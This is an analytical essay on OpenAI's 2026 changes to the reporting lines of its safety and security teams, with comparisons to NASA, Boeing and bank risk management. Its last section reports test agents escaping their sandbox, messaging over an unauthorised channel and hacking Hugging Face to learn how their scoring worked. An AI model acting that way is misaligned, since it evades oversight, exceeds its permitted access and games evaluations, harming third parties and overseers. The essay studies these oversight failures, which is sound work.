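One finding in the same report supports Chen's side. The report criticised NASA for separating its system safety engineers from its mainstream engineers, which left the safety engineers with too little influence on the shuttle's design. NASA's arrangement was therefore about the worst available, because its safety staff depended on the programme for money and were also remote from its technical work.

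The investigators recommended a technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's engineering requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would be independent of the programme's managers but staffed by engineers who could do their own analysis.

An accident report describes one failure in detail, and its writers already know the outcome. Between the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia, NASA flew 87 shuttle missions with many of the same weaknesses. The investigators could trace how dependence weakened the safety staff, but they couldn't show how often a dependent safety office leads to disaster.

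Boeing changed who its engineers reported to after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. They had mostly reported to the executives who ran each aircraft business. In September 2019 the company announced that the engineers would instead report to the chief engineer, Greg Hyslop, who reported to the chief executive. It also created a central safety organisation and a safety committee of the board.

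Boeing took technical staff away from managers with delivery dates, which looks like the reverse of OpenAI's move. But Chen resembles both kinds of manager. Like Hyslop, he ran a technical discipline and could judge the work himself, but he also had a product to finish, as the heads of Boeing's aircraft businesses did.

Boeing's record since then is discouraging. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. That failure happened on the factory floor, so it is weak evidence about where design engineers should report. An expert panel convened by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provided more relevant evidence the following month, when it reported on the Boeing employees who approve designs on the regulator's behalf. It found that a reorganisation had made it harder for managers to interfere with these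 employees or retaliate against them, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

The FAA panel's point applies to OpenAI. Even a tester with a protected right to raise concerns can feel pressure from whoever decides their bonus. OpenAI has not said who decides the pay and promotion of its safety staff, but in most companies it would be the head of their organisation.

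### Whom security chiefs report to

OpenAI's decision to put security under Brockman's engineers was quite conventional. In a survey of 662 chief information security officers by IANS and Artico Search, 64 per cent reported to an IT executive, according to MSSP Alert. The rest reported to someone else, such as the chief executive or general counsel.

Nobody seems to have published a rigorous study that links where a safety team sits to the number of breaches. The closest is *The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information security functions* (Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues, 2018). It found that security staff got on better with their company's internal auditors where the security chief was independent of IT. Companies where the two groups got on well reported more control weaknesses and detected more security incidents, both before and after those incidents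 did serious harm.

A company may detect more incidents because it is better at finding them or because it has more of them, so the number detected is hard to interpret. Better detection seems more likely here, because the companies also caught more incidents early, but the study doesn't show that they suffered less damage.

In *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs*, a post by the consultancy Forrester, 19 per cent of respondents whose security chief reported to the chief executive or board estimated that they had had three to five breaches, compared with 29 per cent of those whose chief reported to IT. This is weak evidence, because the post gives no sample size and leaves out companies with one or two breaches and those with more than five. Forrester was also selling the full report. Companies that let the security chief report to the top may also care more about security to begin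 with.

Forrester's budget figures are a bit more useful, because respondents know their own budgets better than they know how often intruders got in. Somebody higher up challenged the security budget at 34 per cent of the companies where security sat under IT and 25 per cent of those where it reported to the chief executive, a real but modest difference.

The credit bureau Equifax shows how separating security from IT can go wrong. Its security chief once reported to the head of IT, but the two could not work together, so the company moved security into the legal department. The split remained after both people left. According to an analysis quoted by Krebs on Security (2018), IT and security rarely communicated or coordinated ten years later, which left large gaps in security. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of roughly 147 million Americans. Equifax then had its security chief report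 to the chief executive.

The Equifax case supports the argument for putting OpenAI's security team in Scaling. It also suggests that companies often decide who reports to whom based on personalities and later forget the reason.

Two other studies bear on the choice between Altman and Brockman, though neither tests it. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* links chief executives with IT expertise to fewer breaches between 2005 and 2017. If technical knowledge at the top is what helps, Brockman was a reasonable choice, since he had built such systems himself. Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, found that companies whose security chiefs report outside IT had an advantage in operating income, but a company can have high operating income while its model weights are poorly protected.

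### Three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, has proposed that AI companies adopt a risk management model used in banking and other industries. His paper *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) divides the work among three groups, or "lines": the people who build the technology, the people who specialise in managing its risks, and internal auditors who check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs. The auditors report to the board.

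US regulators wrote the scheme into their guidelines for large national banks in September 2014, according to the consulting firm Protiviti (2021). This led banks to move their security chiefs out from under the head of IT and have them report to the chief risk officer, the chief auditor, the finance chief or the chief executive.

Under this scheme, an AI company might make the researcher who starts a training run responsible for running it safely. Risk specialists would decide in advance which test results should stop the run, and could object if the researcher continued. Some months later, an auditor would pick ten runs at random and check whether the specialists saw the logs, whether they objected and what happened next. The auditor would tell the board if the process was a sham, but would not judge whether the model was dangerous.

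OpenAI's structure after the March memo fits the scheme only partly.

| Line | Task | OpenAI after the memo | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Develop and run the models, and own the risks | Research; Scaling | Chen; Brockman |
| Risk specialists | Set limits, test and challenge | Preparedness and other testers in Safety Systems; the security team | Chen; Brockman |
| Internal audit | Check that the system works | No safety audit team that OpenAI has described in public | Would report to the board |

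The last column shows the problem. Before March, the risk specialists and the builders had separate managers below Altman, as the scheme would normally require. Afterwards, the specialists reported to the builders' managers. The members of the board's Safety and Security Committee are part-time directors, so they could receive an auditor's report but could not do the auditing themselves.

Safety Systems is also hard to place in the table, because part of its work is building, which belongs in the top row. Its staff write rules for how models should behave and help train models to follow them. OpenAI's safety organisation had combined building models with judging them well before the handover, though a bank would separate the equivalent jobs of making loans and reviewing them.

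Schuett argues at more length in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture than management would, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. A tester who thinks a model needs another week, but doesn't want to file a formal complaint about the boss, could go to them. He also concedes that auditors slow a company down, that senior managers can capture them, and that their value depends on how well they spot bad practices.

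His caveats are realistic. Internal Auditor, the magazine of the auditors' professional institute, reports that research participants rated cooperation between chief auditors and security chiefs at 3.04 out of 5. Seventeen per cent said they did not cooperate with the other lines at all, and only 8 per cent said they cooperated intensively. AI safety would be harder for auditors than ordinary IT security, because the tests are newer and fewer people understand them.

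### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's two closest rivals also keep much of their safety work close to model development, judging by their own publications. They differ from OpenAI mainly in who reviews the results.

Anthropic also gave a central safety role to a scientist with a large stake in better models. In October 2024 it appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. The post was created by the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework. But under the version of the policy published that month, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release.

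Anthropic also set up a team to find ways its alignment methods and evaluations could fail. Evan Hubinger announced this Alignment Stress-Testing team in January 2024. The team reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, as did METR, which is independent of Anthropic. The team's members worked for the company that wanted to release the models, but they had not written the argument they were judging.

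Google DeepMind combines the two kinds of work even more openly. In an August 2024 post, its safety researchers described an organisation led by Anca Dragan that did both long-term AGI safety research and safety training for Gemini, the company's main model. Separate councils handled review. In April 2025 the company described an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg, which worked with a Responsibility and Safety Council co-chaired by the chief operating officer.

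These documents are older than OpenAI's handover, and either company may have reorganized since. Published organization charts also tend to make oversight look stronger than it is, since a council shown on one might meet only twice a year and approve everything. Still, the documents suggest that placing safety researchers inside research was normal in the industry, and that OpenAI's design was unusual in lacking a clearly separate reviewer below the board.

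### How AI safety differs from banking and spaceflight

A bank's risk office does not make loans, and it can do its job well from outside the lending department by reading the loan files. The best reason to doubt that OpenAI should copy this arrangement is that much AI safety work is research on the model itself, such as changing what it learns from or finding out why it deceives its testers. People who do this work from outside the research organisation will spend much of their time asking for access to training runs, and will hear about new methods late.

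That reason applies to only part of the work, however. Deciding whether a finished test shows a dangerous ability is much more like reviewing a loan. The reviewer needs access to the model, enough computing power and the skill to use them, but doesn't need to have trained the model.

Banks also have decades of records on which loans fail. A risk officer who says a portfolio is too dangerous can point to losses in 1991 and 2008, and a chief executive who disagrees has to explain why this time is different. AI testers have only a few years of results, on models that keep changing, so a head of research who wants to dismiss those results can nearly always find a plausible reason. Independence is therefore more valuable for AI than for banks, because AI testers are less able to persuade with evidence alone and more in need of support from someone with power.

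NASA's case also differs because the shuttle had written requirements, including one that debris should not hit it during launch. When foam struck the wing, a technical authority would have had a clear breach to rule on. Nobody has an equivalent specification for a language model, and an AI company may revise its tests between models. A separate safety authority would have to write many of its own requirements, and would need people who know current research well to do so.

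Regulators can also strengthen a safety team's position inside a company. A bank's risk officer can back up an objection by pointing to an upcoming government examination. OpenAI's safety teams had some outside backing from California's law and the state attorneys general, but no government inspector was going to check how long they had tested Spud.

### Embedded researchers and separate judges

The obvious compromise is to leave most safety researchers inside research and give a smaller group outside it the job of judging the result.

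Suppose a company has 100 people working on safety. Eighty work alongside the model's developers, training it to refuse requests for help with hacking and running quick tests every day. The other twenty report elsewhere and keep a set of hacking tasks that nobody in research has seen. The embedded staff announce that the model now refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests, but when the separate group tests it on their own tasks, it refuses 78 per cent.

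These numbers are invented, but the gap is a familiar problem in machine learning. A model can get good at its developers' tests without getting good at what the tests are supposed to measure. The people who trained it may be honest and still miss this, because they have been looking at the same tests for weeks.

For this to work, the head of research can't set the judges' pay or ration their computing power. The judges also need to read the training logs themselves, or they will know only what the project's staff choose to tell them. And the judges, not the launch team, have to decide when testing is finished. A group without these powers would be in the same position as NASA's safety representatives.

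NASA built something similar after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Its Engineering and Safety Center, founded in 2003, does its own tests and analysis for projects across the agency. It is separate from those projects but stays connected to engineers by drawing on specialists from NASA's other centres.

The design needs twenty people who are good enough to find what eighty colleagues missed, but such people usually have offers to do more exciting research. If they stay away from research for long, their knowledge goes out of date. Rotating them every year or two would help, but a judge who expects to return to the head of research's organisation soon has a reason to be lenient. The embedded staff might also become less careful if they expect the judges to catch whatever they miss.

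These problems are probably manageable at a company of OpenAI's size.

OpenAI already had parts of this design in March 2026. The Safety Advisory Group judged test results, but it did not run the tests, and OpenAI's leadership chose its members. The Preparedness team had the skills to serve as judges. Altman could have kept Scandinaro's Preparedness team reporting to himself, or given it a reporting line to the board's committee, and sent the rest of Safety Systems to Chen. Instead, he moved both the people who built the safeguards and the people who tested them to Chen.

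## How the reporting lines changed again from April to December 2026

The arrangement Altman announced on 24 March lasted less than four months. In July Chen put the safety teams under one of his deputies, and Heidecke left the company. Brockman took on more responsibilities until he was running most of OpenAI day to day, and it became unclear whether the security team still reported to him. Altman does not appear to have taken back either team.

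### April to June

The first change came on 3 April, when Simo began medical leave and Brockman took over the product organisation as well as running Scaling. Simo expected to be away for "several weeks" with a relapse of a chronic illness. The memo about her leave also announced that Lightcap, the chief operating officer, would move to special projects, including a possible joint venture with private equity firms. He would report directly to Altman, according to Axios. Altman had stopped managing the head of safety ten days earlier. Overseeing Lightcap's work on deals fits the priorities Altman had given staff, though Lightcap may already have reported to him.

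On 15 May OpenAI made Brockman's product role official. Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026) quotes a WIRED report that he would lead product strategy in addition to his work on AI infrastructure. OpenAI still expected Simo to return, and said she had worked with him on the changes. But in early July she told staff she was stepping down after her long medical leave. She stayed on as an adviser. Brockman kept the product teams and also took charge of go-to-market strategy, or how the company sells its products.

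The safety side of the March arrangement changed less. Fortune (2026) lists four senior people who left between April and June, all of whom worked on products, science or sales. As far as the public record shows, Heidecke continued to run Safety Systems under Chen for about fifteen weeks, which is too short a time to judge how well the arrangement worked.

### Glaese takes over the safety teams

In the second week of July, Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. She had been vice president of research and head of alignment, the work of getting models to do what people intend, and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. The same week, Heidecke told colleagues he was leaving.

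Chen attributed the change to the faster pace of training and releases. Zeff reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 days earlier and had acknowledged that it showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with previous models.

The change put Altman one step further from the safety teams. Before 24 March, the head of Safety Systems reported directly to Altman. From March there was one manager between them, Chen. From July there were two, Chen and Glaese, who reported to Chen according to the newsletter post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. For the head of preparedness, one level down, the number rose from one to two and then to three. These counts assume that Heidecke had reported directly to Chen.

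A longer reporting chain can lose information. If each manager passes on 80% of the warnings Altman should hear, he hears 80% of them through one manager and 64% through two. The real loss is probably smaller, since managers are most likely to pass on the most serious warnings. Glaese could also deal with many problems herself, perhaps faster than Altman could.

In July, Chen moved the point where the safety and research reporting lines met down a level, from himself to Glaese. The Next Web described the change as merging safety and research under a single leader, but Altman had already put both under one leader, Chen, in March.

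This could affect who settles disputes. If the safety teams wanted computing power that the alignment researchers were using, Glaese could now decide without Chen. If they wanted to pause the training of OpenAI's main model, Chen would probably still decide, unless the people training it also reported to Glaese. OpenAI has not published a list of the research teams she manages, so it is hard to say how much of this authority moved to her.

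The newsletter post argues that the structure matters more than how many safety leaders have left. That is reasonable, but the post's title, which complains that the new boss "does not report to safety", is a little unfair to Glaese. She had run alignment, which most people in the field would count as safety work. The complaint applies better to Chen, who had been above the safety teams since March.

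Jain's interim status was a more practical problem. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was looking for a permanent head. An interim head who hopes to keep the job has some reason not to annoy the people who will make the permanent appointment, presumably Glaese and Chen. An interim head may also find it harder to hire people or to win an argument about next year's computing budget. By 18 August, however, an OpenAI spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without "interim". The company may have given her the job permanently, or the spokesperson may just have shortened the title.

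Gizmodo offered a generous explanation for these changes. It suggested that in an immature industry, the points at which a product needs safety work may keep shifting while the company figures out how best to build it. On that reading, OpenAI was moving its staff to follow the work. But each move also disrupts the teams' work, because a new manager needs weeks to learn which testers tend to raise false alarms and which speak up only when something is badly wrong. The safety teams got two new managers above them in under four months.

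### The people who left

In July, three people who had long worked on safety at OpenAI left or said they were leaving. None is known to have blamed the March handover.

Heidecke was due to leave at the end of the month and doesn't appear to have given a public reason. Chen thanked him in a statement. WIRED reported that his departure followed the reorganisation, but that doesn't establish that the reorganisation caused it.

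Achiam told colleagues on 7 July that he would leave after nearly nine years. He joined as an intern, became a safety researcher, and had been chief futurist since his Mission Alignment team closed in February. According to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company*, a summary of WIRED's reporting, he told staff that no single incident had led him to leave. He planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major labs. OpenAI did not name a replacement.

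Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, also left in July. Axios reported her departure without giving a reason. Her exit drew less attention than the other two but may have mattered more to the release procedure, because she chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025. A spokesperson told the AI newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI had by then consolidated all safety governance under that group.

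It is unclear whether Agarwal still chaired the group when she left. The Preparedness Framework sets one-year terms, so someone else may have taken over by the summer of 2026. If she was still chair, OpenAI lost the head of its main safety organisation and the head of its main safety committee in the same month.

More departures followed. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August after less than a year, according to a Financial Times report that Axios cites.

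David Robinson gave much fuller reasons for leaving in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and had led transparency work on the safety team, including the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He thought OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and called for the rigour of a nuclear power plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

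Robinson blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. Leike made a similar complaint in May 2024, when the safety organisation had a different structure and head. If both were right, the problem is older than the March handover, and giving the safety teams back to Altman would not have solved it. But culture and structure are hard to separate, because a company's rush from launch to launch comes partly from giving the people who want to launch more authority than those who want to wait.

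### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. The Next Web, which had based an article on the report, added the denial to the top of its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

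| | Financial Times | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | No, OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July | Yes, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" |
| Who does the work? | Senior staff within existing teams, divided by subject | Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement |
| Who manages them? | Not named | Saachi Jain |

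The two accounts agree more than the headlines suggested. According to both, the work continues and different people are responsible for different kinds of risk. Nobody seems to have lost a job. The accounts disagree mainly about whether several specialists who share a manager still count as a team.

That is partly a question of words, but in practice a team has somebody whose main job is to look at all its results together. Suppose a model scores just below the High threshold in both hacking and AI self-improvement. Each specialist could reasonably report that the model had passed. Someone looking at both results might worry that the two abilities together make the model more dangerous than either score implies.

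Altman had hired Scandinaro as head of preparedness in February. According to OpenAI's statement, which doesn't mention him, the subject leaders reported to Jain, who also ran everything else in Safety Systems. If they reported to her directly, a head of preparedness would seem to have had little left to run. Scandinaro may have become one of the subject leaders, moved to another job or left, or the spokesperson may have omitted his level of management to keep the statement short.

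OpenAI had also divided preparedness work by subject in 2025, before it returned to a single head of preparedness. By August 2026, about six months after filling that job, it had divided the work again. The earlier arrangement at least had the Safety Advisory Group, under Agarwal, to bring the results together. The group presumably still existed in August, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced who was leading it.

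A decent argument for dividing the work is that specialists can do more when they sit with researchers who know their subject. A biologist who tests whether AI models help people make pathogens has little to say about browser exploits. The Financial Times, according to The Next Web, reported that OpenAI divided the work to streamline before selling shares to the public. Both reasons could be true. I would find OpenAI's denial more persuasive if the company had named the head of the team it said still existed.

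Axios cited a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy" reorganisation that same month.

### Brockman's widening job

By August, Brockman controlled four arms of the company, according to the reporter Hayden Field in The Verge's podcast episode *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. They were scaling; core product and platform; consumer products, including ChatGPT; and a group that combined core infrastructure with advertising, data science and growth.

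Her list leaves out the research organisation, so her count evidently covers the business and engineering side of OpenAI. No public account describes Chen as reporting to Brockman, so the safety teams probably stayed outside Brockman's formal control. He still had a good deal of influence over them. He spoke for the company about integrating safety and security with model development, and in September he was the public face of the Astra launch. Field also expected him to face hard choices about how to divide OpenAI's limited computing power, which research and product were competing for. Safety staff need it to run their tests.

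Brockman's role grew mostly because other people left. In August, OpenAI lost Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer of eight months, and Lightcap, who said he was leaving to start something new. Dali Rajic, formerly president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, replaced Dresser. Parekh pointed out that Brockman, not Altman, supplied the quotation for the announcement of Dresser's departure. Field did not think Brockman had a master plan. Posts fell vacant, and he was the person Altman trusted. He had resigned in protest when the board fired Altman in 2023.

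Field saw Altman's withdrawal from daily management as a continuation of an older trend. She described him as concentrating on the stock market listing and the company's long-term direction, with only a few direct reports. By August, the March handover of safety and security looked more like an early step in giving up most day-to-day management than a judgement about those two teams.

The leadership of OpenAI's datacenter work also changed. Hoeschele, who had run Stargate under Brockman, left for Meta with two colleagues. Chris Malone, the head of datacenters, also left. Sachin Katti, who had come from Intel in late 2025, took over Stargate in March, around the time of the handover, which may have freed some of Brockman's time for security. On 14 October OpenAI put compute and infrastructure under Uday Ruddarraju, while Katti prepared to become an adviser. Ruddarraju had run infrastructure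 at Elon Musk's xAI before joining OpenAI in July 2025, according to *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026).

It is unclear whether Ruddarraju reported to Brockman, but he probably did, because Brockman was overseeing infrastructure in August. If so, the October change may have made Brockman's job more manageable by giving him one person to deal with on compute and infrastructure instead of two or more.

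### Whether security stayed with him

No public statement since March seems to specify whom OpenAI's security team reports to. The best reason to think it stayed with Brockman is that he ran nearly every part of the company it could have moved to. In March the team joined Scaling, which was then an engineering organisation. By August "scaling" seems to have meant something else, because Parekh describes the "scaling" arm as covering virtually every part of the commercial operation, and Field lists core infrastructure separately. The security team may have stayed in Scaling or moved to infrastructure with the machines it protects, but Brockman ran both.

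In September he discussed at length in public how OpenAI was securing its systems, which is consistent with this. But as president he was presenting a new model with dangerous hacking abilities, so he would have talked about security whoever managed the team. The closer integration of research, safety and security that he promised in August could have meant moving some security staff under Chen. Altman could also have taken the team back without announcing it.

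If security did stay with Brockman, its position was stronger in one respect, because he could now order repairs in the product teams as well as in engineering. But the head of security had to compete for his attention with ChatGPT, advertising and a planned stock market listing. Brockman's conflict of interest over security had also grown. In March, it was mainly that security work could reduce computing capacity, but by August he was also responsible for most of OpenAI's revenue and for sales and launches that security work can delay.

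The Information's November article, *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, connects Brockman with a dispute about safety in its headline. It opens with an August phone call in which he told Dresser that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end. The cybersecurity in the headline may well be a line of business, given that Rajic came from Wiz, and if so it is not evidence of who guarded OpenAI's own systems. The headline also doesn't show who was on the other side of the "showdown", or whether it was about the safety teams. The headline does suggest that by November reporters saw Brockman as a central figure in arguments about safety at OpenAI, although the safety teams had gone to Chen.

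The table shows the reporting lines at three points in 2026. The December column uses the latest public information, which for the safety teams dates from August.

| | End of March | End of July | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke | Saachi Jain (interim) | Saachi Jain, probably |
| Who oversaw safety | Mark Chen | Mia Glaese, under Chen | Mia Glaese, under Chen, probably |
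| Managers between the head of Safety Systems and Altman | One | Two | Two, probably |
| Preparedness work | Dylan Scandinaro, under Heidecke | Disputed | Separate leaders for each subject, under Jain |
| Who oversaw security | Greg Brockman | Unconfirmed; Brockman is the last known | Unconfirmed; Brockman is the last known |

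## The Hugging Face break-in and the training pause

In July 2026, less than four months after the handover, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The break-in was the first serious test of the arrangement Altman had announced. Chen was responsible for the safety teams throughout, and Brockman was probably still responsible for security.

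### The break-in

OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking and, as usual for such tests, had turned off some safeguards. The tests ran on computers that should have had no open connection to the internet. The models worked as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. On 8 July some of these agents reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

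In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents also used four accounts on other services. On 19 July they got deep into OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI said that none of this affected its customers' data.

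The agents did all this to cheat on a test. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, examined the records at OpenAI's request. They counted 1,200 agents exchanging messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, 700 of which joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents already had the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, because the scoring might detect how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check how agents got their answers, so the break-in did not improve their results.

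The incident soon had political consequences. On 23 July a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which named the incident as an example. In late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own and reported it to law enforcement, according to Fortune (2026). It disclosed the incident publicly on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity inside the company. OpenAI's investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

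OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the unauthorised channel and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test and to the agents' messages. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. By 5 July the agents had knocked out an internal service, and responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

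| Step | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting by an OpenAI team to the first known security alert | About 26 May to 27 June | About 32 |
| That alert to the one that exposed the agents' activity | 27 June to 19 July | 22 |
| Start of the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 11 to 20 July | 9 |
| Discovery to public disclosure | 20 to 21 July | 1 |
| Discovery to the end of all work on the main research model | 20 to 25 July | 5 |
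| Discovery to the restart of the largest training run | 20 July to 28 August | 39 |
| Public warning about Astra to its release | 7 August to 3 September | 27 |

OpenAI was slow to understand the problem but fairly quick to act once it did. The decision of 27 June is therefore better evidence of how everyday oversight worked than the pause is. By 20 July OpenAI's models had attacked another company, and any chief executive would have heard about that regardless of who reported to him. In June the problem was one alert among many, and the people on call had to decide whether to raise it with a senior manager.

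They may not have had clear rules for deciding, since OpenAI wrote that it would "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI did already have a response plan for AI safety incidents.

The May warning might also have got lost between the two organisations that Altman had put in charge. If Chen's researchers saw the agents' messages and Brockman's security staff handled the July outage, the only manager they shared was Altman. This is conjecture, because OpenAI does not identify the team that saw the messages. But the company did acknowledge that novel behaviour by agents doesn't always fit neatly as either a safety or a security incident. Safety and security had been separate teams under Altman too, so the same warning could have got lost before March.

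### The pause

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to its August post on pacing model development, OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly. It then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the incident. Six days later, they found another version from that family still in use and shut it down too. An order from leadership is evidently not enough to stop a model at a company of OpenAI's size, because someone has to find every copy.

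OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, but continued some smaller-scale training and testing, as well as product work. It used the time to harden its research systems by isolating risky programs more strictly from one another and from the internet, removing access that staff and software did not need, and extending its monitoring. It also began testing these defences with simulated attacks. It gave priority to safety and alignment research when moving work to the more secure systems.

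OpenAI has not published the dates of the two-week pause. By 30 July, Altman had said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If he meant the same pause, it began between 20 and 30 July and ended by about 13 August.

OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, although a different model from the same family had got into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

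The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longest. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. The large runs were for future versions of Astra, so pausing them did not by itself delay the version released on 3 September. OpenAI first gave that version to a limited group of organisations, and paying subscribers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

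Experts estimated that the computing power used to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Even the higher figure is less than six hours of OpenAI's revenue at its March rate. The delays to research probably cost much more, but OpenAI has given no figure.

It is also unclear how much the break-in influenced OpenAI's decision to slow down. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." Altman attributed the decision to a collection of research observations of "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models, according to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*, a summary of Heath's article for Time. thezvi thought misalignment was perhaps the main reason, with the break-in and the models'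 growing abilities also contributing.

The reason for the pause matters for judging the executives. Stopping training because of results that only a company's own staff have seen is better evidence that its internal oversight works than stopping in response to a public crisis, after its models attack somebody else.

### What Altman, Brockman and Chen said

On the day of the disclosure, Altman called the break-in "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). He later said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". When OpenAI announced the pause, he wrote on X that it had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

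He also told Heath that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. By the day of Astra's release, five months after he gave up direct oversight of the safety teams, he expected OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety", as he said in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

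Brockman was more defensive. He told journalists that the attack was "indicative of the times we are in" and suggested that companies were struggling to measure everything their models could do, according to Forlini's *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). He later wrote in a blog post that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports.

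In September an interviewer at Stratechery told Brockman that OpenAI had not seemed particularly concerned about cybersecurity before the incident, and asked why it had not tested its own defences earlier. Brockman replied that the company had isolated the test. He conceded that "a couple of months ago could have also been the time" to make security a priority, but said that earlier models would have found far fewer weaknesses. Weaker models would have helped less with the search, but OpenAI could still have had people check the test environment, and in February it had announced a programme for models with strong hacking skills.

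Chen does not appear to have commented publicly on the break-in or the pause. Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke for the research side. At a briefing in August, he called for tools to coordinate such slowdowns between companies and countries. In a September essay, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

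As with Astra's release, neither the three executives nor OpenAI's documents have identified who decided on the pause. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that teams from across the company had reported regularly to "executive leadership", without naming anyone. In its first disclosure of the incident (OpenAI, 2026), the company promised a review overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee and said it was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls. As head of research, Chen was the obvious person to order the pause, but Altman may have ordered it himself, or the committee may have insisted on it.

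The public record also does not show when each executive first heard about the agents' behaviour, or who approved the restart of testing on 7 July. METR and Redwood could not answer these questions, because OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face, but not the warnings in May and June or the response.

### Executives who could halt their own training

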